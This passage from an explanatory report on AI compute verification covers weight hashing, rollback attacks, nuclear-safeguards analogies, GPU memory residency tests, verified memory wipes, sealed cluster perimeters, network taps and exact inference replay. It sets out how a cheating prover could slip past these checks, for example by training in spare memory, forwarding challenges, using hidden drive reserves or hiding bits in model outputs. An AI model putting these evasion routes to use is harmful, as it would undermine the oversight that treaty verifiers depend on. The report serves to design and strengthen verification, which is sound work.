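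RATA would not transfer directly to accelerators. It protects a few kilobytes of program memory, which rarely changes. An accelerator has tens of gigabytes of HBM and writes to it constantly during inference, so the hardware would have to distinguish the region that holds the weights from the rest.

A more basic difference is that the small devices can run a program only from the protected memory, so malware can't run without being recorded. An accelerator could train a second model in another part of its memory without writing to the declared weights. A write record could therefore show that the declared weights stayed unchanged throughout, but not that nothing else was in memory.

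Suitable hardware for accelerators is at the proposal stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) mentions proposals for chiplets, small chips built into the HBM, that would monitor memory traffic. *SILK*, the design that authenticates weights every time the chip reads them, keeps a more limited record, a counter that its guard circuit updates whenever a check fails. If somebody tried to run altered weights through the guard and then restored the originals, the counter would still show the failure, unless they could reset it.

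### Protecting the record itself

A record of changes is also data, so it is useless if the prover can save it along with the weights and later restore both. Security researchers call this a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (2025) gives an example in which a protected program allows only a few guesses at a password and stores the number of guesses on disk. An attacker can use up the guesses, crash the program, restore the disk to its earlier state, and repeat this until a guess succeeds.

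The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease or reset. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how several systems use one. They hash each piece of stored data, hash those hashes together, add the counter's current value, and sign the result. Suppose a program saves its records when the counter is at 41 and again when it is at 42. If someone restores the earlier version, its signature is still valid, but it was signed with the number 41 and the counter now reads 42, so the program detects that the version is out of date.

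According to *CRISP* (2024), Intel's counters were too slow and too limited in use to be practical, and the ones in ordinary computers' security chips are also slow and wear out quickly. These limits matter a lot for a database that changes every second, but they should matter much less for weights that change only when an operator loads a model.

Crashes are harder to handle. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a machine that advances its counter and then fails before saving the matching record. After it restarts, the record is one step behind the counter, as it would be after a rollback, so the program may wrongly report a rollback by an honest operator. A verifier of AI hardware would regularly face such cases because failures are frequent in large clusters.

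Most of these systems protect an honest program from the owner of the machine it runs on. Under a treaty, the program may belong to the prover, who would have no reason to advance the counter after a forbidden change. The hardware would therefore have to advance the counter regardless of what the prover's software did.

The same applies to the firmware that keeps the record. Shavit points out that a chipmaker may already have signed older firmware that does no logging. A prover could run the old version for most of the year and install the new one shortly before an inspection. Shavit proposes preventing chips from going back to old firmware and having them attest early on that they have installed the new version. Like the log of an electronic seal, all these records depend on hardware that the prover can't alter undetected.

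Cryptographers have also tried to prove, without such a record, that a condition held throughout a period. In *Proof of Storage-Time*, Ateniese, Chen and colleagues studied how a storage company could prove that a customer's data had been continuously available to it. But a prover could produce such a proof from a copy of the weights on a disk while its accelerators ran something else.

### What it costs to restore data

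Restored data matches the original exactly, but restoring it takes time, bandwidth, storage and power. If each accelerator has a 50 GB shard and can load data from a disk at 10 GB per second, reloading the shard takes five seconds. Reloading the whole model takes no longer if every accelerator has its own connection. One or two ordinary disks can hold the spare copy of a 1 TB model.

A verifier watching the right connection would easily notice a 50 GB transfer. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 KB of text, so 50 GB is as much data as 12.5 million answers. The transfer may be innocent, however, because operators also reload models after crashes and software updates. If the spare copy is on a disk inside the cluster, nothing crosses the cluster's outer boundary.

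*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes how to record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. These fingerprints would not reveal a reload from a disk inside the cluster, but a prover who trains a new model usually has to bring in training data and will eventually want to take the new model out.

The forbidden training also lasts much longer than the reload, so it makes more sense to look for the training. If it takes three weeks, the verifier has that long to notice unusual power use or network traffic, but only five seconds to notice the original weights being restored.

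While accelerators are training, they have less capacity to serve the declared model. If the prover claims that they were answering questions the whole time, the verifier can have a sample of the claimed answers recomputed. However, accelerators add long lists of numbers in varying orders and round as they go, so the same calculation can give slightly different results, and a cheating prover could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that accounting for the order of the additions made it possible to predict the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip.

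Recomputation provides evidence about past activity, which a hash of the weights cannot provide. But it shows only that the declared model produced an answer, not which machine ran it. The prover could have used undeclared accelerators to produce the answers while the declared ones were training.

In theory, a cheater might not need a spare copy. Complexity theorists study "catalytic" computation, in which a program uses memory that is already full of someone else's data, alters the data as it works, and restores every bit before it finishes. This is probably of little use for training a model, but it shows that memory can be used for computation even if it holds the right data before and after.

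### Borrowed nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors also have to deal with temporary substitution. Suppose two reactor sites each declare 100 spare fuel assemblies, but the state has secretly removed ten from the second site. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday and count 100. On Tuesday night, a truck takes ten assemblies from the first site to the second, where the inspectors count 100 on Thursday. They have counted 200 assemblies, although the two sites hold only 190.

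The IAEA counters this in several ways. In simultaneous inspections, teams visit both sites at the same time or within a short period. In this example, teams that arrive together find 100 assemblies at one site and 90 at the other. Inspectors can also seal the assemblies they count on Monday, so that nobody can move them to the second site without breaking a seal.

At plants that make fuel, the IAEA can use short-notice random inspections instead. The operator sends operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors compare the data with what is in the plant. The operator must declare its stock before knowing whether an inspector will check it, so the declaration works like a commitment.

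Nuclear verification is still difficult. Inspectors can cover only the sites they know about, and a state might fill gaps in its inventory with material borrowed from a secret store. It might also use dummy assemblies, which inspectors can detect only by measuring them.

But all these countermeasures depend on an assembly being in only one place at a time, and model weights can be in many. If verifiers checked two data centres at the same moment, both could hold genuine copies of the same model, and both would pass. This wouldn't be suspicious, because operators routinely run many copies of a popular model. The verifiers would learn what both sites held at that moment, but not what either had held over the previous month.

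Borrowed fuel also has different serial numbers and a different reactor history from the fuel it replaces, and a careful measurement might reveal this. Restored weights are bit-for-bit identical to the originals, so no measurement of the weights could tell them apart.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

Nuclear material is conserved, apart from known changes such as radioactive decay and nuclear reactions in a reactor. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 100 kg, 92 kg is left. They can hide the deficit with false records or borrowed material, but inspectors can still find it by measuring everything. Someone who copies a 1 TB model leaves the original 1 TB in place, so the digital equivalent of material unaccounted for would be zero however many copies they made.

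Some safeguards agreements that cover only particular items let a state, with the IAEA's consent, remove material from safeguards if it substitutes other material of suitable quantity and quality. The agency can accept this because one kilogram of plutonium can replace another of the same quality. For model weights, the quantity of data is irrelevant, because a file of the same size containing different numbers is a different model.

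The IAEA can also end safeguards on material once it has been used up or diluted so much that nobody can recover it. A verifier could watch a prover delete a model and still not know whether there was a copy elsewhere. Shavit similarly argues that once someone has trained a model in violation of an agreement, they can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

A prover can therefore keep the declared weights unchanged while training a second copy, either in spare memory on the same accelerators or in another building. Even perfect monitoring of the declared accelerators would not reveal a copy in another building.

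*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers how hard it would be to find such a building. It cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but had located facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. It was looking for large, visible sites, however, and a determined government could find more.

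According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above that level. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden capacity will become infeasible sooner than monitoring declared sites or tracking new chips.

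The prover might not need to train a full second copy, because LoRA trains only small added matrices, known as an adapter. For a square matrix in the original model with 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million weights, a typical adapter consists of two thin matrices, one 8,192 × 16 and the other 16 × 8,192. Together they have about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which examines the resources needed to prove that an AI computation is correct, lists fixed weights as a useful property of these workloads. The base model stays the same between inference requests and between steps of adapter training. A check that the base weights are fixed therefore can't distinguish inference from this kind of training.

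An unchanged model can also help train another model without any change to the memory of the accelerators that run it. It might write millions of worked answers that somebody then uses as training data at another site. The prover might then be breaking the agreement even though all four claims about "unchanged" weights were true of the declared accelerators.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with reactors, where every declared fuel assembly can stay in place while the operator irradiates undeclared uranium. One IAEA response is to measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water and calculate how much power the reactor has produced, which can reveal irradiation that a count of the fuel would miss. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what the accelerators do as well as what they store.

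Computing capacity is in fact conserved in a way that weights are not. An accelerator can't be in two buildings at once, and it can do only a limited amount of work in an hour. A verifier could draw up a balance for computing time:

unexplained time = total accelerator time − time spent on verified work − verified idle time

A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 720,000 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 95 percent of them, 36,000 are unaccounted for, which is enough for about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training at the same speed as before. MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring for new training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the unexplained 5 percent could hide a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 19 months at that rate.

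### Checking weights is cheap and exact

Digital data also has an advantage over nuclear material in that it can be measured without error. For a plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel between two stocktakings, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of 1 percent in the balance, or a standard deviation of about 10 kg. If the errors are normally distributed and inspectors want to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, they have to ignore any discrepancy below 1.645 × 10, or about 16 kg. The true loss has to be twice as large, or about 33 kg, to have a 95 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. This is four times the 8 kg that the IAEA considers possibly enough for a nuclear explosive.

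A state could also take a little nuclear material at a time, so that each loss is too small to distinguish from measurement error. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it partly by adding up the discrepancies over several accounting periods.

Checking model weights involves no measurement error that could hide a change. An accidental change has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of leaving the model's 256-bit hash the same, which is effectively zero. The check takes minutes, and the verifier can repeat it as often as it likes. The verifier needs a trustworthy way to read the actual memory, but nuclear inspectors also need trustworthy instruments.

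After a gap in monitoring, measuring nuclear material again may be expensive or even impossible, but if inspectors can measure all of it, they will know whether a substantial amount is missing. A verifier of weights can find out within minutes whether the right model is present, but will still not know what the accelerators did during the gap.

Nuclear work also tends to leave physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe equipment and walls with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can reveal, for example, that a plant once handled uranium at a higher enrichment than it declared. If someone replaces a model's weights and later restores the originals, the restored weights hold no trace of the replacement, so a verifier needs records made at the time to know what happened in between.

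## Testing what an accelerator's memory holds

A signed hash of the weights is only as trustworthy as the device that signs it. A verifier can rely less on the device by using two physical limits. An accelerator has a fixed amount of fast memory, and it takes noticeably longer to read data from anywhere else. If the verifier can make the prover keep particular data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the prover can't use that space for anything else.

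### The residency test

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe a residency test for cases in which neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it can be trusted:

1. The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's HBM.
2. At a random moment, the verifier sends a set of nonces.
3. The GPU computes a hash from the nonces and the stored data. Intermediate results determine which data it has to read next, so it can't prepare the answer in advance.
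4. The verifier checks that the answer is correct and that it arrived in time.

The data must be incompressible, or the prover could store a shorter version and use the freed space. Random data meets this condition because any given compression method can shorten only about one random string in 2^80 by ten bytes or more.

If the prover has moved the data out of HBM, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. The extra delay is roughly

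ΔT ≈ S / B

where S is the amount of data the hash reads and B is the bandwidth of the link.

Monfared and colleagues tried this on an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data. In some runs the data was in HBM, and in others they forced it into the host computer's main memory, which the GPU reaches over PCIe. Across 550 measurements, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds and were easy to tell apart. They could still be told apart when the test ran over a network, and when the GPU read through the data shortly beforehand to speed up its answer.

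The H100's connection to the host carries about 64 GB per second, so reading all 60 GB through it would take almost a second. If the gap was close to 350 milliseconds, each challenge probably read only part of the data. This is acceptable as long as the prover can't predict which part.

### Running models beside the test

The researchers then ran language models of different sizes on the same H100. The smaller models fitted beside the challenge data, and the answers stayed fast. The weights of the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, take up 36 GB even at 4 bits each, but the challenge data already took up 60 of the 80 GB. Part of the challenge data therefore spilled into the host's memory, and the answers became visibly slower. A prover could keep the answers fast by leaving the challenge data in HBM and moving part of the model out instead, but the model would then run much more slowly.

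When the test issued challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, power consumption hardly rose and the models produced text at almost their normal speed. Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of continuous puzzle that keep the processor busy. These used more power, and those based on repeated hashing or squaring also slowed the models noticeably. Such puzzles can indicate how hard a GPU is working on something else, but they reveal little about what is in its memory.

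In this experiment, the residency test occupied three quarters of the H100's HBM, and an operator would hardly accept losing that much memory on every accelerator in a working data centre.

### What a fast answer leaves open

Monfared and colleagues neither set a formal threshold for when an answer counts as late nor quantified how often the test would flag an honest prover or miss a dishonest one. They describe their measurements as indicators of use, not cryptographic proof.

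The missing error rates matter most if a prover moves out only some of the data. If the delay is proportional to the share moved out of HBM, moving 6 of the 60 GB would add about 35 milliseconds, which the verifier would have to distinguish from the delays that ordinary inference causes. The experiment shows a large difference in delay between moving none of the data and moving all of it, but it does not show the smallest amount of moved data that the test can detect.

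The slow case in the experiment was relatively easy to detect because the data was in the host's memory. Servers often link their GPUs directly, and on an H100 these links are about seven times as fast as the connection to the host. By the same proportional estimate, data on a neighbouring GPU would produce a gap of about 50 milliseconds instead of 350.

A prover could even forward the whole challenge to another H100 that holds the data. Only the nonces and the answer would need to be sent, which takes well under a millisecond inside a data centre. The researchers propose a fingerprint based on the small rounding differences between types of GPU, which would reveal an answer from a different type of chip but can't distinguish two H100s. They consider this acceptable for their purposes, but it would not be under an inference-only declaration, because the prover might own a hidden H100 nearby.

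The verifier could give every declared accelerator different random data and challenge all of them at once. The accelerators would then have no room to hold each other's data, so only an undeclared machine could help one of them answer. To rule that out, the verifier must monitor the network.

### Using the weights as the challenge data

Random data occupies memory that the operator would rather use for a model. The declared weights have to be in HBM anyway, so a verifier could request a hash of them instead and time the response. A correct hash returned on time would be evidence that the weights were in fast memory and not on a disk.

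A trusted machine would still have to check the answer against its own copy of the weights. Weights are also less suitable than random data, partly because they can be compressed. Lossless compression typically shrinks weights in a common 16-bit format by around 30 percent, so a prover might compress a 50 GB shard to 35 GB and free 15 GB of memory. It would have to decompress the right pieces in time to answer, but GPUs can decompress quickly.

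Copies are a bigger problem, because if 100 accelerators are supposed to hold the same shard, one that does could answer the challenges sent to the other 99. Challenging all 100 at the same moment with different nonces would make this much harder, since that one accelerator would have to compute 100 hashes in the time allowed for one.

Even a perfect test of the weights would not cover the rest of the memory, such as the 30 GB left over on an 80 GB accelerator holding a 50 GB shard. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, not counting intermediate results, so 30 GB is enough for a model with about 1.9 billion weights. If 1,000 accelerators pooled their spare memory over fast links, they could hold the training state of a model with about 1.9 trillion weights.

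The verifier can shrink this space by filling part of it with random challenge data. Adding 20 GB of filler would leave 10 GB free on each accelerator, but the 1,000 accelerators together could still train a model with about 600 billion weights. The filler would also reduce the number of users the operator could serve at once, because their conversations need the same memory. Residency tests can therefore limit hidden training on a single accelerator fairly well, but a large cluster also needs limits on communication between accelerators.

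Idle accelerators are easier to check because they need no working memory. The verifier can fill nearly all of an idle accelerator's memory with random data and keep issuing challenges, an approach researchers call memory exhaustion. A prover who wanted to use the accelerator would have to discard some of the data and risk failing the next challenge.

### Filling memory in order to erase it

Verified erasure takes the same idea further by filling all of a device's memory at once. Computer scientists developed it for small connected devices such as sensors, which are often infected with malware and too cheap to contain secure hardware. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, set out a protocol with three stages:

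1. **Fill.** The device fills its memory with data that the verifier has chosen.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and times each reply.
3. **Verify.** The verifier accepts the erasure if every reply was correct and on time.

A memory that can hold 80 GB can't hold 80 GB of random data and a hidden model as well. To keep 8 GB of old data, the prover has to leave out 8 GB of the random data, so it will give wrong answers for a tenth of the locations. The odds are the same as for sampling blocks of a model, so this prover would pass 71 challenges with a probability of 0.9^71, or about 0.06 percent. To have a 99.9 percent chance of detecting that 0.1 percent of the data is missing, the verifier needs about 6,900 challenges, which would take about seven seconds at one per millisecond.

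The verifier must know how much memory the device has. An Nvidia H200 has 141 GB of HBM. If a prover passed one off as an 80 GB H100, the verifier would fill only that much and leave 61 GB untouched. Someone therefore has to inspect the hardware before the counting argument works.

The other assumption is that the device answers without outside help. Earlier protocols required the device to be completely isolated, for example inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues proved that isolation is unnecessary if any outside helper is too far away to reply before the deadline.

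The verifier can fill the memory by sending as much random data as the memory holds, or by sending a short seed from which the device calculates the data. With a seed, a cheating device could discard the data and recalculate each answer on request. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by arranging the calculation as a network in which each value is a hash of several earlier ones. To recalculate a missing value, the device would have to recalculate a long chain of earlier values, which takes longer than the deadline allows. They proved that the method erases all but a small proportion of the memory.

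### A comparison on small devices

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven protocols on three microcontrollers and reports that none was best in every case. The verifier was a laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth.

On the fastest device, the quickest protocol took 1.3 seconds to process 8 KB, but it guarantees erasing only 1/32 of the memory. Another took 1.9 seconds and provably erases all of it if the device gets no outside help. The protocols from Bursuc and colleagues do not need that condition. With 71 timed challenges, they guarantee erasing 90 percent of the memory, and the fastest of them took 7.2 seconds. Guaranteeing 99 percent would have required hundreds of challenges, which the researchers considered inefficient over Bluetooth.

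Sending the random data instead of calculating it was among the fastest methods on the two slower devices but the slowest on the third, mainly because their Bluetooth equipment differed. Gil-Pons and colleagues concluded that network speed affected the results more than earlier theoretical work had suggested.

The experiments measured speed and did not wipe a whole device. They erased at most 8 KB of the fastest microcontroller's 440 KB of memory, because erasing more risked overwriting the erasure program. That program can't erase itself, and its hash function alone occupied between 1 and 25 KB. AI servers have the same problem on a larger scale.

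### Amodo Design's tests

*Memory Wipes* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, applies the protocol from Bursuc and colleagues to much larger machines. The firm first wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, along with an attached disk. It then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200s and used the results to estimate times for the newer GB200. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists memory wipes among several verification technologies the firm is working on.

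The software first has to bypass the operating system's memory management. A program normally uses virtual memory, which the operating system maps onto the physical chips and may move to disk unnoticed. A program that appears to have filled the memory may therefore not have written to all of the physical chips. Amodo Design built the erasing program into the core of a stripped-down version of Linux so it could write to the physical memory directly.

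Calculating the data was slow because the device must compute many values that it later discards. For 130 GiB of memory, the simplest arrangement needed about 2,000 times as many hashes as it kept and would have taken around 61 hours. Dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller network, made the calculation far quicker, but smaller networks also make missing values easier to recalculate.

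Amodo Design assumed that the prover has one millisecond to reply, enough time for a cheating prover to compute 40,900 hashes at 40.9 million per second. The company therefore chose a network in which recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes. A chip twice as fast could compute 81,800 hashes before the deadline and cheat, so a verifier who suspected that the prover had better hardware would need larger networks and a longer wipe.

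| What is wiped | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HBM and main memory of one GB200 compute tray | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on an H200 server |
| One 1 TB disk | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB disk |

All the trays in a rack have to be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move old data from a tray that is waiting to one that has finished. Since each tray calculates its own data, wiping a rack should take about as long as wiping a single tray.

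One millisecond is a cautious assumption about recalculation, because it gives the cheat more time than an honest device needs. But it also leaves ample time to fetch the answer from somewhere else. A fast disk can reply in about a tenth of a millisecond, and a signal can travel through 100 km of optical fibre and back in one millisecond. The verifier can deal with helpers inside the rack by filling every device in it at once. The verifier would have to shorten the deadline considerably, disconnect the rack or watch its connections to deal with helpers outside.

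### Why disks are so slow

The disk in the test had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB, its speed fell and fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Many drives have a small, fast area that absorbs short bursts of data, and writing to the rest is much slower. Ordinary users seldom notice the slowdown because they seldom fill a whole disk at once, as a wipe must.

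The 24-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation from one drive and is probably too high. Spreading the 15 TB over four drives and writing to all of them at once would cut the time to about six hours. With better drives writing at a sustained 4 GB per second, 15 TB would take about an hour, although calculating the data might then become the bottleneck. Amodo Design plans to test parallel writing and may use the GPUs to calculate data for the disks.

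Solid-state drives are also hard to wipe completely. According to Intel, they usually contain more physical storage than the operating system can access, so that they can replace worn or faulty areas. Filling a drive from outside does not overwrite this reserve. If 15 TB of drives had another 10 percent in reserve, 1.5 TB would survive the wipe, enough for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. To use this reserve, the prover would need to modify the software inside the drives, which a state could presumably do.

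Estimates of how much memory the test leaves unwiped may differ so much because they count different things. Online discussion of the test has put the amount at more than 100 TB per rack, whereas Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB in total. The larger figure seems to include the drives' hidden reserves, while Amodo Design was apparently referring to memory that the operating system and drivers need during the wipe. Even 1 GiB could hold a LoRA adapter for a large model. An adapter with 0.4 percent as many weights as its 70-billion-weight base model takes up about 560 MB at 16 bits per weight.

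### Moving the disks out of the rack

Both difficulties would disappear if the racks had no disks. Servers could start up over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did in Amodo Design's test, and load their models from storage elsewhere in the building. A wipe would then take about 43 minutes instead of a day, and the rack would have no hidden reserves.

The prover could still copy data out before the wipe and bring it back afterwards. A network link of 400 gigabits per second can carry a 1 TB model in 20 seconds, far less time than a 43-minute wipe takes. The wipe is therefore useful only if the verifier controls what the rack can load afterwards. For example, the rack could be connected only to a store of registered models, whose hashes a trusted device checks as the files go in.

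When the disks are inside the rack, the prover can save a half-trained model and reload it without sending anything through the rack's external connections. Moving the disks outside forces the prover to send the whole training state out and back at every wipe, over a link that the verifier can watch. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state of a model with a trillion weights is 16 TB.

Amodo Design lists how to design such a data centre as an open question, along with how to wipe the memory in network switches. Amodo Design also graded memory wipes "uncertain" in a review of the engineering work that AI verification would need, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source project that is building test software for such verification.

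### A new starting point

After a gap in monitoring, verified erasure could re-establish what an accelerator's memory holds, much as a complete new measurement does for a store of nuclear material. The verifier would wipe a rack, watch the registered weights being loaded, and confirm their hash. If the wipe covered all of the rack's memory, that memory would then hold only the unaltered registered weights and the approved software. A residency test alone can't establish this, because it covers only the memory that the verifier has filled.

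A successful wipe, like a new hash, doesn't show what the accelerators did during the gap. It also doesn't affect a forbidden model that the prover has already copied to another building.

A wipe may also destroy evidence. The memory and disks of a rack used for training might contain fragments of training data, saved versions of the model or logs, so a prover with something to hide might welcome a wipe. Before the wipe, a verifier with reason for suspicion should have the prover commit to the contents of the disks and memory, and keep a sealed copy on site for later investigation.

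## Sealing and watching an AI cluster

Memory wipes and residency tests depend on the verifier knowing what enters and leaves the data centre. Containment and surveillance give inspectors this knowledge for nuclear material.

Unlike a cask of spent fuel, which needs almost nothing from outside, a working AI cluster cannot be closed and left for years. It needs electricity, cooling, a constant flow of questions and answers, and engineers to replace broken parts. Its containment therefore has to be a boundary with a few openings, and surveillance has to cover every opening.

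Three detailed proposals for doing this are *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, wrote or led all three, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Enclosures

An enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or an entire data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares these options. The paper is part of FlexHEG, a programme commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

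Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past use, and that nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to a breach it detects, for example by erasing its keys or discharging capacitors into the chip to destroy it. That response matters if an agreement is meant to constrain a party that openly abandons it. When North Korea cut the IAEA's seals in 2002, it still had its fuel rods, but a state that broke into tamper-responsive enclosures would be left with accelerators that no longer worked.

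Like a metal seal, an enclosure needs an identity that nobody can copy. One option is a physically unclonable function, which turns random physical details of an object, such as the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure's walls, into a secret key. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the key is lost and the enclosure can no longer sign anything. This method needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

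Heat makes a cluster harder to seal than a drum. One Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 72 in a full rack can release about 86 kilowatts, and the air or liquid that carries this heat away has to cross the sealed boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio waves to check that the foam is undisturbed. Liquid could instead circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

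Manufacturers already sell small cryptographic devices in tamper-responsive cases, and four models have the highest rating under the American standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

### The boundary around a cluster

In Cankaya's proposals, the main containment is a perimeter around a group of accelerators. The verifier monitors every data connection that crosses it. For inference, the group can be a pod of a few hundred accelerators, because a pod can hold and run a large model on its own. A training run spread over several pods would have to send its updates through the monitored connections, which limits the size of a hidden training run.

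Guards and cameras would watch the outside of the building, the people who enter, the equipment they touch and the monitors' cabling. Radio and acoustic sensors would check for attempts to send data by means other than the cables, and would send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would work in teams with varied backgrounds so that they could also watch each other.

Some data could still escape by radio, sound or the power supply. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that holding such leaks below about a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to leak. But a 560 MB LoRA adapter would take only 52 days, so a limit that protects against the theft of a whole model does not stop a prover from extracting the results of a small amount of training.

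### How a network tap records traffic

A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that uses taps to commit the prover to everything that crosses the perimeter. For an answer on its way out, it would work like this:

1. The answer leaves the cluster as a series of packets, each with a header (the addressing information) and a payload (the content).
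2. The gateway overwrites header fields that the prover could use to hide a message. Where a field has to be random, the prover and verifier generate the number together, so neither can choose it.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries no message.
4. A processor hashes the payloads of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
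5. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover an identical copy of the signal. Both sides record when the hash arrived.
6. The prover stores the payloads, along with a list of which questions and answers each hash covers.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. If the cluster sends a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. The tap doesn't need to detect where an answer begins or ends, so its circuits can be very simple.

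Grouping packets also protects privacy. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 and find the match. Putting 100 packets in each hash leaves far too many possibilities to try.

The prover has to store a lot of data, but the storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. That is 40 GB per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and less wasteful packaging would considerably reduce the amount of data.

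The researchers have so far only simulated this design in software, but similar components exist. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers at high speed, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

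### Challenging the record

The verifier now has a list of hashes and no idea what they stand for. To audit them, it picks some at random:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into an isolated room in the prover's data centre.
2. The prover supplies the stored payloads, the matching entries from its list, and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Computers in the room hash the payloads. If the result doesn't match, the prover has failed the challenge.
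4. The computers load the declared weights and run the same question through the model again.
5. They compare the new output with the recorded one, and check that the work was of a permitted kind.
6. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

The prover commits to the payloads before it learns which hashes the verifier will pick. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate future tests.

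### Repeating a computation exactly

Step 5 works best if an honest replay gives exactly the same numbers, rounding errors included. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that this is usually possible if the prover records five things:

- the type of accelerator;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
- how the operator divided the model among accelerators;
- the version of every piece of software;
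- the batch size (the number of requests processed together) at each step.

Of these, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the prover has to log just one extra number per step.

Cankaya ran models from several developers repeatedly with these conditions fixed. The results matched bit for bit, even on different chips of the same type, except for some models with weights stored as integers. Those models used a routine in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Switching to a different routine fixed the mismatch for one of them.

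Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so the verifier does not need the same chips. Most of the tests covered single blocks of Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model. In one test of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched. A complete pass through the model also matched on an A100. With 100-token inputs on an H100, however, about 38 percent of the values in one step differed, because Nvidia's standard library had switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not imitate.

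If the prover had used other weights, the replay would produce different numbers inside the model and usually different words. A very small change to the weights might leave the words the same. To catch such a change, the prover can also commit to a hash of the values in the model's last layer, which depend on all the earlier calculations.

Replaying a sample takes little computing power. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 randomly chosen ones gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^3200). The required sample does not grow with the size of the data centre. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could replay the sample in a day, though imitating the rounding would increase the computation at least tenfold.

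### What the taps and replay can miss

A prover could hide a message in the model's answers. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, so a prover could choose between them to send one bit at a time. If the replay tolerates rounding differences, about 0.1 bits per token remain available for this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the effect for 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens per second each:

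200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

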